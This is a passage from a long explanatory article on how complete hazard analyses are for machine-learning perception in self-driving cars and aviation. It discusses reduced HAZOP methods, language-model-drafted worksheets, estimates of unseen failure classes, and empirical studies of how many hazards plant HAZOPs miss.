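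The method found more varied and more severe failures than random search and several other approaches. Retraining the tested network on the resulting pictures raised its accuracy by eight percentage points. But an optimiser can explore only the parameters it is given, and this one varies only where the car is and which way it faces, so it won't discover a problem with fog.

The optimiser may also find combinations that would never occur. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by comparing combinations with past incident reports. One version of the program uses an evolutionary search to combine possible causes of an outcome such as a damaged aircraft. It scores each combination by how many of its parts have occurred together with that outcome before.

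Suppose the search produces a combination of icing, darkness and a failed flight computer. Past reports link each factor and two of the three possible pairs to the outcome, but never all three factors together. The score is 3/3 + 2/3 + 0/1 = 1.67 out of a possible 3. The combination must also differ from any past event.

This is a sensible way to remove nonsense, and a single precedent is enough because it counts only whether something has ever happened. However, a dangerous combination with no precedent gets a low score. The researchers also judged how realistic the results were by how closely they resembled other past reports, which is weak evidence of how well the method finds new kinds of accident.

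### Language models that draft and rate entries

In the aviation program, a language model turns the chosen causes into an account of the incident. Other researchers use language models to write the worksheet. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report generating about 200 rows in 20 minutes for one chemical process. A team that spent five minutes on each row would need nearly 17 hours. But Liang and Sin had no industrial worksheets to compare the rows with, so their result doesn't show how good the rows are.

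Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant diagram and a standard prompt, then compared their worksheets with an expert one. All four were more than 86 per cent similar to the expert worksheet by a standard measure of overlap, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. The suggested safeguards were also heavily biased towards procedures. The models included GPT-4o and are now old, so current ones may do better, but the gap between similarity and validity is a reason not to judge a draft by how professional it looks.

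Software can at least make sure that a model doesn't skip any rows. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for ways a control action could be unsafe. The tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply.

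The same arrangement would suit a HAZOP grid, where the software could create all P × G rows. However, the model also lists the controllers and actions, and the tool creates no slots for any controller the model omits. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 18 of 21 known principles for such tools, while a weaker pair recovered 12. This test measured recall of design principles, not physical hazards, but it shows how much the result can depend on the model.

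Models may be particularly likely to miss combined deviations. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five older models 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models almost always recognised when one sensor exceeded its limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was still below its limit. Such a model would be a poor choice for deciding which combinations a team can ignore.

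Rating entries is also difficult. Car makers judge a hazardous event by how often the situation arises, how severe the injuries could be, and how easily people could avoid them. A standard table turns these ratings into a safety class, or into a category that requires no special safety measures. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 real cases that engineers had rated and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them.

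The models were good at naming the people at risk but poor at choosing the safety class, where the best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight. Across all nine models, they put 14.9 per cent of the cases that engineers had given a safety class into the category without special measures. This rose to 41.0 per cent when the models were asked to write out their reasoning first. These errors are serious because they remove real hazards from the list that engineers go on to study. All the cases concern one malfunction, unwanted drive force, so the rates may differ for others.

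A flawed draft can also affect the people who check it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes four ways this could happen. Analysts may adopt the draft's categories, spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for missing ones, and doubt any hazard that only they have found. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis.

This argument is theoretical, and Siddique's figure of 60 to 70 per cent of effort going into checking is an estimate. The most relevant measurement Siddique cites comes from a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants weren't analysing hazards, but the concern is plausible. In the CheckList experiment, a list of topics helped people find more faults but left them to think of each test themselves, whereas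 a finished worksheet leaves analysts much less to think of.

Siddique suggests that analysts either write their own list first and then use the model to look for omissions, or merge their list with one the model produced independently. Both approaches take longer than correcting a draft, but they protect the team's own ideas.

### What cheap rows can buy

The cheapest model in the study by Lee and colleagues cost $0.011 per worksheet. If such a worksheet contains 30 entries, a rough assumption, the drafting costs for CV-HAZOP's 52 parameters and 17 guidewords would be:

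| Deviations at once | Entries | Cost of drafting | Checking time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 884 | $0.32 | 74 hours |
| Two | 383,214 | $141 | 31,935 hours |
| Three | 108,577,300 | $40,000 | 9 million hours |
| Four | 22.6 billion | $8.3 million | 1.9 billion hours |
| Five | 3.7 trillion | $1.4 billion | 310 billion hours |

Drafting all P × G single deviations costs almost nothing, and a car maker could afford to draft even the triples. Triples are impractical because the drafts have to be checked. If only 19 to 37 per cent of the entries for pairs were valid, people would have to find and remove between 240,000 and 310,000 invalid ones. A second model could do the checking, but if it made the same mistakes as the models Wu and colleagues tested, it would discard about one in seven of the entries that matter.

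Better and cheaper models will improve these figures, but each additional deviation in this table multiplies the number of entries by between 160 and 430. If drafting became a thousand times cheaper, four deviations at once would cost about $8,300, but five would still cost $1.4 million. The complete set of about 2 × 10^65 joint states would still be too large to draft.

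## What the reduced analysis misses and how to estimate it

A team that names, combines and ranks its parameters carefully can still miss a hazard in two ways. The cause may be a property that isn't on the list, or it may vary among inputs that the list treats as the same. In the second case, a model can pass on the image the team tested and fail on others in the same cell. The team can't list the hazards it has missed, but it can sometimes estimate how often the system will encounter them.

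Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, put both losses into one formula for a model's overall risk:

R = Σ p(o) × R(o)

Here o is a cell, such as red cars in a city, p(o) is how often it occurs, and R(o) is the model's average loss over the images in it. If a parameter is missing, the sum has no separate term for the affected inputs, and their failures are averaged into other cells. If the images within a cell differ, R(o) may be far from the loss on any one of them. Moustafa and colleagues propose filling gaps in the data with artificial images, but they give no measurements.

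The boundary between the two losses depends on the list of parameters, because any difference between images in the same cell can become a parameter once somebody adds it to the list. Until then, even a large set of images can lack examples of that difference. A thousand pictures taken on dry days, for instance, may not contain a single raincoat.

### A cause that isn't on the list

*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) gives a real example of an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, such as raincoats. Its training data apparently included nothing from rain or construction zones, where people often wear yellow. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suggests that such a system may learn to treat anything yellow as a road sign.

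Clothing colour isn't among the ten dimensions of Bosch's street-crossing scene. The closest is the person's contrast with the background, and a yellow coat on a grey street has strong contrast, which is normally the easier value. A team could therefore test all 9,216 combinations without photographing a yellow coat. An ontology that includes pedestrians' clothes, like the one Zipfl and colleagues describe, would at least have a place for the colour. The case shows that a sensible list can omit a real cause, but Koopman's team found the fault in testing, not after an accident, so we can't tell from it how often such omissions injure people.

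Other missing entries are stranger, such as the stop signs Koopman has seen at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to fighter jets. The head of the self-driving company May Mobility uses the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, according to Tech Brew (2026).

The missing parameter can also be a relation between ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Koopman points out that the essential difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A list with "pedestrian", "pole" and "stop sign" would put both scenes in the same cell, although they require different behaviour.

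### Different results within one cell

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows pictures in which a detector missed one person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. Few parameter lists would distinguish these people from others the detector found. The Fraunhofer researchers found a similar effect when they changed only a simulated pedestrian's position.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) measures variation within categories of traffic. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues trained a network to sort three-second recordings from German motorways into categories, based on the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. They then checked whether the main vehicles in each category all did the same thing next: keep their lane, move left or move right. Their measure, entropy, is 0 if every main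 vehicle in a category does the same thing and 1.585 if the three outcomes are equally common.

| Categories in use | Average entropy, training data | Average entropy, new data |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.042 | 0.56 |
| 128 | 0.021 | 0.53 |
| 253 | 0.004 | 0.35 |

An entropy of 0.56 corresponds to a category in which 87 per cent of vehicles do one thing and 13 per cent another. The categories looked almost uniform in the data Roßberg and colleagues used to create them, but much less so in new data. A team that checks its cells only against its own collection could also overestimate how uniform they are. The numbers come from drivers' movements rather than images or a model's errors, so they don't apply to a camera.

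Fixing a model can make a tested image even less representative of its cell. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox" of software testing, in which developers who rerun the same simulations and fix bugs until the system passes remove only the bugs those tests can find. Other bugs may remain in situations that differ only slightly. If developers retrain a detector on a picture of a child in a red coat until the detector passes, the picture is no longer good evidence of how it handles children in other coats.

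### How long it takes to meet a rare condition

Suppose a condition occurs in a proportion p of scenes, and the scenes are independent. The chance that n scenes all lack it is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once, a team needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. For a condition that occurs in one scene in a million, n is exactly 2,995,731. If each scene lasts ten seconds, one car would have to drive day and night for almost a year. After only a million scenes, the car would still have a 37 per cent chance of never having met the condition.

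The rule also works in reverse. If a condition hasn't appeared in three million independent scenes, a team can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than one in a million scenes. Testing a condition takes many more scenes than encountering it once. If it occurs once in a million scenes, collecting the 299 examples needed to detect a failure rate of one in a hundred would take about 300 million scenes.

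Encountering all of m equally rare conditions takes more scenes than encountering one, but not m times as many. The chance of missing at least one is no more than m × (1 − p)^n, so about ln(20m)/p scenes are enough for a 95% chance of encountering them all. A thousand conditions, each with a frequency of one in a million, would need about 9.9 million scenes.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues use this reasoning to decide when to stop collecting driving data. They start with the known types of scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in, and add a hypothetical undiscovered type with frequency p. Then they simulate random draws until every type has appeared. Roßberg and colleagues did the same with their motorway categories. The table gives the number of scenarios needed for 95 per cent confidence.

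| Known types | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact form of the 3/p rule | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| 15, motorway (Hauer and colleagues) | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 30, city (Hauer and colleagues) | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| 64, motorway (Roßberg and colleagues) | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128, motorway (Roßberg and colleagues) | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
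| 253, motorway (Roßberg and colleagues) | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The simple rule works when the undiscovered type is much rarer than the known ones. The figure of 332,544 is about 11 per cent too high for no obvious reason. The rule fails for the city list at p = 0.001 because half of the 30 known types are rarer than that. Hauer and colleagues made up both lists in the table, so the simulations test the method but provide no evidence about real roads.

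Roßberg and colleagues' 9,841 training scenarios, taken from real recordings, are more than enough for 64 categories at p = 0.001, but far too few for 128 or 253. The jump in the amount of data needed probably comes from categories with only one or two examples, since one example in 9,841 is a frequency of about 0.0001. Scenarios within finer categories are more alike, but finer categories take much more data to complete, and they found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories. They had also balanced the data so that moving left, moving right and staying in lane were about equally common, so these frequencies aren't those of a real motorway.

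### Estimating the share of failures still unseen

The 3/p rule applies to conditions of a chosen frequency. But a team that keeps finding new kinds of failure in its log needs to know how likely the next failure is to be of a kind it hasn't seen. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives this probability from a simple count.

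Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has sorted 400 recorded failures into classes, and that 12 of the classes contain only one failure. The estimate is 12/400, so about 3 per cent of future failures should come from classes the team hasn't seen. Only those 12 failures would have been the first of their class if they had come last, because each of the other 388 shares its class with at least one other failure. The next failure should be the first of its class about as often.

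This 3 per cent is a share of failures, so a system that fails once in 10,000 scenes should produce a new kind of failure about once in 333,000 scenes.

The estimate is slightly too high on average. If class i accounts for a share p_i of all failures, the expected estimate after n failures is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), and the expected true unseen share is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that this bias makes the estimate a cautious guide for releasing software. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, the average estimate after 25 reports was 29.3 per cent and the average true share was 27.7 per cent. However, the upper bound holds only on average, and the estimate was lower than the true share in 47 per cent of those simulations.

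An estimate from a small log is also very uncertain. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on how AI systems discover new knowledge, gives the error in standard guarantees as roughly 1/√N for N observations, ignoring constants and smaller terms. For 400 failures, that is 5 percentage points, which is more than the 3 per cent estimate. The actual error is often smaller because these guarantees cover unfavourable cases, but the estimate is still not exact.

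### Merging classes changes the answer

The estimate depends on which failures the team counts as the same. These are different ways to sort the same 400 invented failures:

| Change to the classes | Classes with one failure | Estimated unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3% |
| Merge four single failures into "unusual clothing" | 8 | 2% |
| Merge all 12 single failures into six pairs | 0 | 0% |
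| Split ten classes of two failures each | 32 | 8% |
| Give every failure its own class | 400 | 100% |

Merging classes cannot raise the estimate, so a team that wanted a low figure could get one by using broad classes. Coverage figures have the same weakness. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that a database can reach 100 per cent on one of its measures with only two categories, driving on a motorway and on any other road.

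Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect on 1,533 recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 states, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gave 78. Each refinement put a larger share of the data into states with too few examples. With an even finer division of another set of recordings, 95 per cent of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and take the match as a sign that the problem is general. The problem probably is general, but the match is weak evidence for that, because a coarser or finer division would have given a different percentage.

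A team therefore needs a rule for defining its classes that doesn't depend on the answer it wants. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest a good one in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They count a failure as new if the existing fixes wouldn't have prevented it. Under this rule, a yellow raincoat and a yellow safety vest belong in the same class if the same retraining fixes the failures on both.

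### When the log doesn't match the road

Good-Turing assumes that future failures will come from the same source as the recorded ones, with the same frequencies. But roads change, and Bogdoll and colleagues point out that people constantly create new objects and modify old ones. Conditions also vary by place, and Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. A hundred cars in one city could record three million scenes in a few days, but the scenes wouldn't be independent because they would all have the same weather.

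The model also changes when developers retrain it. The failures in the old log came from the previous version, so the count has to start again.

How a team finds failures matters just as much. *Assurances in Software Testing*, a 2018 roadmap for the field, describes how researchers took the estimate, which ecologists use to predict undiscovered species, and applied it to programs that generate random inputs to find bugs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas object that such a result describes the generator's inputs and not what users do. The same is true of failures from a covering array or an optimiser, because neither selects scenes with the frequency at which a driver meets them. A list with one entry per defect is no use either, because every class would then contain one failure and the estimate would always be 100 per cent.

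Developers keep checking the estimate while they test, and a developer who stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop after a lucky run. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 10 per cent of sessions will produce a new kind of failure. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with a capital of 1. A session that produces a new kind of failure multiplies the capital by 0.1, and any other session multiplies it by 1.1. If the true chance of a new kind of failure is 10 per cent or more, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the true chance is lower. Reaching it takes 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure,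 compared with 29 for a single check planned in advance. The full method averages over many sizes of bet and many starting points, because new kinds of failure are common early in testing.

Li and colleagues tried it on 5,001 sessions in which AI agents wrote software for real users. They used a language model to describe the failures, then grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. The chance that the next session would contain a failure from an unseen category started at about 15 per cent and fell slowly to below 10 per cent. Confirming that it was below 10 per cent took 3,045 sessions on average. The 538 categories came from at most 1,033 sessions with failures, so they were narrow, and broader categories would have given a lower chance.

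The method can also handle test tasks that differ from real use, but only if the developer knows by how much. It doesn't account for how serious a failure is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if an almost impossible event could do unlimited damage. Koopman makes a similar point using Powerball. A million tickets will almost certainly not include the grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million per ticket, although it matters more than any other outcome.

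None of these estimates identifies the missing condition. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses significance tests to check how well a model of the known causes explains the observed failures. If the fit is poor, the method adds a new condition instead of simply rejecting the model. A person still has to work out what the condition is, as with the groups of failures found by subgroup discovery.

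### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman's 2018 presentation explains why a long test may achieve very little. Suppose a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers test it for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they see. The benefit depends on how many kinds there are. The last row of the table gives the Good-Turing estimate for Koopman's numbers, assuming surprises occur independently.

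| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | far more, if every fix works | 1.01 million |
| Good-Turing estimate before the fixes | almost 0% | about 99% |

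In the second case, the frequency of surprises has a heavy tail. Each kind is extremely rare, but together they account for nearly all the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which introduces Koopman's position paper, warns that this could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure as it occurs. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, also treat seemingly endless rare events as a critical obstacle to matching the safety of human drivers.

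The table also suggests a partial reply, because the two vehicles have the same number of surprises, and so the same apparent failure rate, but completely different Good-Turing estimates. A company with a good log can therefore find out whether its tail is heavy. Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, and a count like this is a better way to settle the question than examples of strange objects. But if the estimate is 99 per cent, the company learns only that its fixes aren't working.

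Another reply is that many surprises may need the same fix. A car that stops for any large object in its path doesn't need separate training for disco balls and kangaroos. Koopman's position paper accepts that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help. But Koopman now doubts that such fixes always work, citing a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. The difficulty there was getting the cars to stop, since any sensible list of parameters would already include school buses.

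That example also shows a weakness in Koopman's current argument. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and says that any mistake by a self-driving vehicle is therefore an edge case unless equipment is defective. Under this definition, a few common weaknesses would count as edge cases just as thousands of rare ones would, so robotaxis' mistakes alone can't show that the tail is heavy.

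Koopman proposes deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable rather than trying to find every case in advance. Robotaxi companies already use remote staff to help with situations the vehicle can't handle. This works only if the vehicle detects when it needs help, and the person understands the scene, has time to act and makes few mistakes. Detecting the need for help is particularly difficult because learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

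Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, similarly accept that many inputs will remain untested. They recommend a runtime monitor, a program that looks for unfamiliar inputs while the system is operating, and suggest measuring the remaining risk by the failures it misses. In the invented example, a monitor that caught nine in ten failures of unseen kinds would reduce their rate from one in 333,000 scenes to one in 3.3 million. To check this, engineers would have to test the monitor on whole classes of failure kept out of its development, because catching familiar failures is little evidence that it would catch new ones.

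## Whether the reduced analysis is still systematic

People call a hazard analysis systematic for at least five reasons, and some of these can apply to an analysis when others don't.

| Meaning | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair visited | The team considers each listed pair of guideword and parameter and records the outcome | Look for missing rows |
| Omissions explained | Anyone can look up why the team left something out | Pick an omission and ask for the reason |
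| Repeatable | Another competent team would produce much the same list | Have a second team do the work without seeing the first list |
| Complete for a model | The list contains every deviation that a stated model of the system allows | Compare the list with the model |
| Complete for the world | The list contains every deviation that can happen | Nobody can confirm this, though one accident can disprove it |

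A team that fills in all 28 cells for the refuelling hose, including the 14 it discards, has considered every pair of guideword and parameter. If it notes why it dropped "no temperature", it has also explained that omission. The list is only roughly repeatable, because another team might keep a deviation that this one discarded. It is complete only for a model in which a hose has flow, pressure, temperature and composition, so it can miss hazards outside that model, such as a sailor tripping over the hose on deck.

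Repeatability is close to what ICI originally wanted, which was a review that depended less on who took part.

A systematic analysis must visit every pair, but the records often can't show that the team did so. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* after the UK brought in new offshore safety rules in 1992. Only a minority made an entry for every guideword, and a few recorded only the items that led to an action. A missing row in such records could mean that the team found no hazard or that it never considered the pair. Rushton and colleagues concluded that incomplete records substantially undermine any attempt to check a study's quality.

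Aoanan (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP)*, similarly complains that expert teams in the car industry often leave too little record of how they reached their results. Aoanan's alternative starts from a diagram of a feature's functions. For each function, the analyst records the faults it creates separately from those it passes on, so a reader can trace a hazard back to the function where it began.

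### What each reduction keeps

The table applies the five meanings to the main ways of shortening an analysis, with classical HAZOP for comparison.

| Method | Every pair visited | Omissions explained | Repeatable | Complete for a model | Complete for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical HAZOP | Yes | Only with full records | Partly | Yes, for deviations | No |
| Semantic parameters | Yes | Not for unlisted parameters | Not measured | Partly | No |
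| Ontologies | Yes, if the list is short enough | Yes, by its rules | If teams share the ontology | Yes | No |
| t-wise sampling | Yes, up to t at once | By one general rule | If teams share the values | Yes, up to t at once | No |
| Grouping | Only the groups | If the team keeps the old list | Not measured | Only at the level of groups | No |
| Ranking | Yes, before the cut | Yes | Doubtful | Not below the cut | No |
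| Search | No | No | No | No | No |

Several of these entries are open to argument, beginning with whether a list of semantic parameters can be complete for a model. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) explains why a plant's list can be complete. It analyses a Danish batch unit that separates methanol from another product, and describes HAZOP as "internally complete" for disturbances in a model built on mass and energy balances. Whatever enters a vessel must leave it or accumulate there, so an analyst can also list the ways the plant model itself might be wrong. It could lack a place where material or energy collects, a route between two such places, a substance or form of energy, or a property of a substance.

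Their own analysis had gaps of this kind. For example, the forms did not account for height, so the team overlooked that methanol could run back down a riser and escape through the charging pump.

CV-HAZOP has something similar for light. Zendel and colleagues drew partly on the rendering equation, which computer graphics programs use to calculate how much light reaches a virtual camera from each point in a scene. An analyst can follow the light's path and check that each stage has parameters. But no law of physics limits what clothing a pedestrian might wear, or how a set of training images might be unbalanced. The list of parameters can be close to complete for a model of how light becomes an image, but not for what a neural network does with the image.

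Omissions are easier to explain with an ontology, because its rules specify which scenes are excluded. Those rules can still be wrong, as with the rule that umbrellas are open only in rain. Repeatability also depends on who writes the ontology, since two teams will get the same pairs if they share one but may not if they each write their own.

T-wise sampling leaves out combinations for a weaker reason than the hose team had for dropping "no temperature". The team's reason was specific to that deviation. When a covering array for pairs leaves out a dark, underexposed scene with a slow pedestrian, the only reason is that the scene combines more than two deviations. That reason applies equally to harmless and deadly triples, and it doesn't show that anybody considered this one. A general rule is acceptable if there is evidence that larger combinations seldom matter for the model in question,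 but Wan and Wang's results are a reason not to assume that.

Testing a deviation also covers less than discussing it in a meeting, because a worksheet row covers a whole range of values and a test covers only the images it uses.

Grouping harms the analysis least if the team keeps the original list. For WildDash, a column could be added to the old checklist to record each hazard's group and the images that contain it. This would take little work and would show whether any image contains a wiper.

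With ranking, the score and the cut-off explain every omission, but another team might score differently. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the British military. Of the 35 hazards on both lists, the contractors gave 23 the same severity. Seven differed by one grade, three by two grades, and two by three grades, the gap between negligible and catastrophic. Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. But even if two teams with the same design disagreed half as often, the same severity cut-off would remove different hazards for each team.

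A search does not work through a fixed list of deviations. Rerunning it with the same random seed produces the same tests, but with a different seed it may miss a whole type of crash, as Klück and colleagues found. A search is more useful for checking an existing list, because a failure that matches no listed deviation shows that the list has a gap.

### Whether the guidewords still do the work

Zendel and colleagues call their result an "exhaustive checklist" but also say it is "not considered final" and expect to add lessons from testing and from systems in use. These statements are consistent if "exhaustive" means that the experts went through all 884 pairs. But they also suggest that a test dataset can be made complete by including every relevant hazard on the list. An unfinished list can't guarantee this, because the list would have to include every relevant hazard that exists in the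 world.

Critics object that most of the work has moved to choosing the parameters, where guidewords don't help. Primatech holds that a standard guideword applied to a parameter can produce any conceivable deviation from the design intent. This is probably true, but somebody has to list the parameter first. "Other than" produces the yellow raincoat that Koopman's team encountered only if clothing colour is on the list. Primatech also says that no universal standard exists for what a design intent should specify, and recommends that teams write a design intent for each node and take the parameters from it. Teams can't do this quickly for a pedestrian detector, because none of its nodes is small enough.

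Baybutt's 2015 critique of HAZOP raises similar points about ordinary plants. In Primatech's summary, the weaknesses include difficulty identifying parameters and handling multiple deviations, as well as the limits of the guidewords. These are manageable for a pipe because its parameters are few and mostly standard, but for an image the choice of parameters determines most of the result.

The critics are right about where the effort now goes, but guidewords can still help extend a list that someone has started, as they did for Kramer and colleagues' model of the environment. The CheckList experiment also suggests that prompts are useful even when incomplete.

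The disagreement is partly about which kind of completeness to expect. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, asks of any analysis whether you have thought of everything and, if so, how you know. Ladkin says that HAZOP can't answer these questions, and proposes a method of deriving safety requirements that is meant to. But in a later exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, finds it odd that people call completeness impossible, because any decent method has some test of completeness relative to a starting point. Drew Rae, whom Ladkin quotes in the same exchange, adds that a team can settle the question only if it can build a complete causal model of the system for the properties it cares about, and keep that model accurate.

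Mass and energy balances come fairly close to such a model for a vessel in a chemical plant. Nobody has one for a learned detector, and each round of retraining would make it outdated. A team can therefore test whether its list is complete for a description of the scene, but not for the ways the detector might respond to that scene.

### How complete a plant HAZOP is

Defenders of the reduced analysis reply that classical HAZOP never covered every real-world hazard either. The process safety specialists Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) likewise say in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* that existing methods, including HAZOP, don't guarantee completeness, and they call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. It is harder to say how much these methods miss. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*,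 pointed out that critics often called such analyses incomplete without a sound basis, because so few people had evaluated the methods scientifically.

Suokas had already tried to do so in a 1985 dissertation. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, examined HAZOP and a method for analysing work tasks in three ways:

- Separate analysts studied the same object independently, which measures how far they agree.
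- Suokas compared the results with those of other methods, counting only hazards that the method is supposed to find.
- Suokas compared the results with records of actual accidents.

Caseley and colleagues report that agreement on hazards in HAZOP reached 100 per cent in only one of three studies, and fell as low as 50 per cent when the comparison included deviations and permanent weaknesses in the workplace. They also report that HAZOP found 89 per cent of the hazards within its scope and 71 per cent of those in accident reports. Suokas blames the omissions partly on the search procedure, which is closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm.

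A later study, Suokas and Pyy's *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (1988), gives a lower figure. Suokas and Pyy collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank, and judged which contributing factors four methods, including HAZOP, would have identified in a plant-wide study. They put the share at 55 per cent overall, with 66 per cent for physical factors, 49 per cent for human factors and 33 per cent for management and information factors. These figures are judgements about analyses that nobody carried out, and they don't separate HAZOP from the other three methods.

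Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, say that studies done after an incident commonly find that teams had identified only half of the important scenarios. Such studies probably understate how well HAZOP works, because a hazard that a team found and removed never causes an incident to investigate.

Analysts followed the Danish distillation unit from design into operation. They first identified about 200 significant hazards, and commissioning revealed about 20 more that nobody could have identified from the diagrams. Taylor and colleagues therefore estimate that the desk work was about 90 per cent complete, assuming that commissioning revealed all the remaining hazards. But the desk work included much more than HAZOP. A separate analysis of possible operator errors led to 23 changes in the plant, and a 20-minute session with a checklist based on about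 2,000 past accidents found one more hazard.

The same project also gives a rough test of repeatability. The team had analysed an earlier version of the plant with much of the same equipment. For the five corresponding vessels, the earlier study recorded 9 disturbances and led to 2 modifications, while the later one recorded 19 and led to 12. The team attributes the increase to a printed list of causes, which helped most near the end of long sessions, when imagination and patience were running out. The plants weren't identical, so the list can't account for all of the difference, but the difference is large for nominally the same procedure.

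The two military contractors provide a better test because both worked from the same requirements and standard and spent about the same effort. They used HAZOP along with checklists and past experience. Independent auditors compared the hazard lists midway through the project and again at the end, and the second auditor didn't see the first auditor's results.

| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
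| Hazards found by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in total | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated true total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

Even simple hazards went missing. One contractor listed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, and neither listed both.

The last row uses a method that biologists developed to count animals. They tag some, release them, and see what share of the next catch has tags. Here, the hazards on one list are the tagged animals, and the estimate is

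N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of the lists and N₁₂ is the number of hazards on both. At the end of the project, contractor 1 had found 35 of contractor 2's 41 hazards, or 85 per cent. If it had found the same share of all hazards, the total would be 40/0.85, or about 47.

The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose a system has 60 hazards, 40 obvious and 20 obscure, and each of two teams finds 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones. Each team will list 38 hazards, with about 33 on both lists. The formula gives a total of 44, and the teams have together found 43, so they would think they had nearly finished when 17 were still missing. The contractors' final estimate of 46.9, when they had found 46 hazards, could also be too low for this reason.

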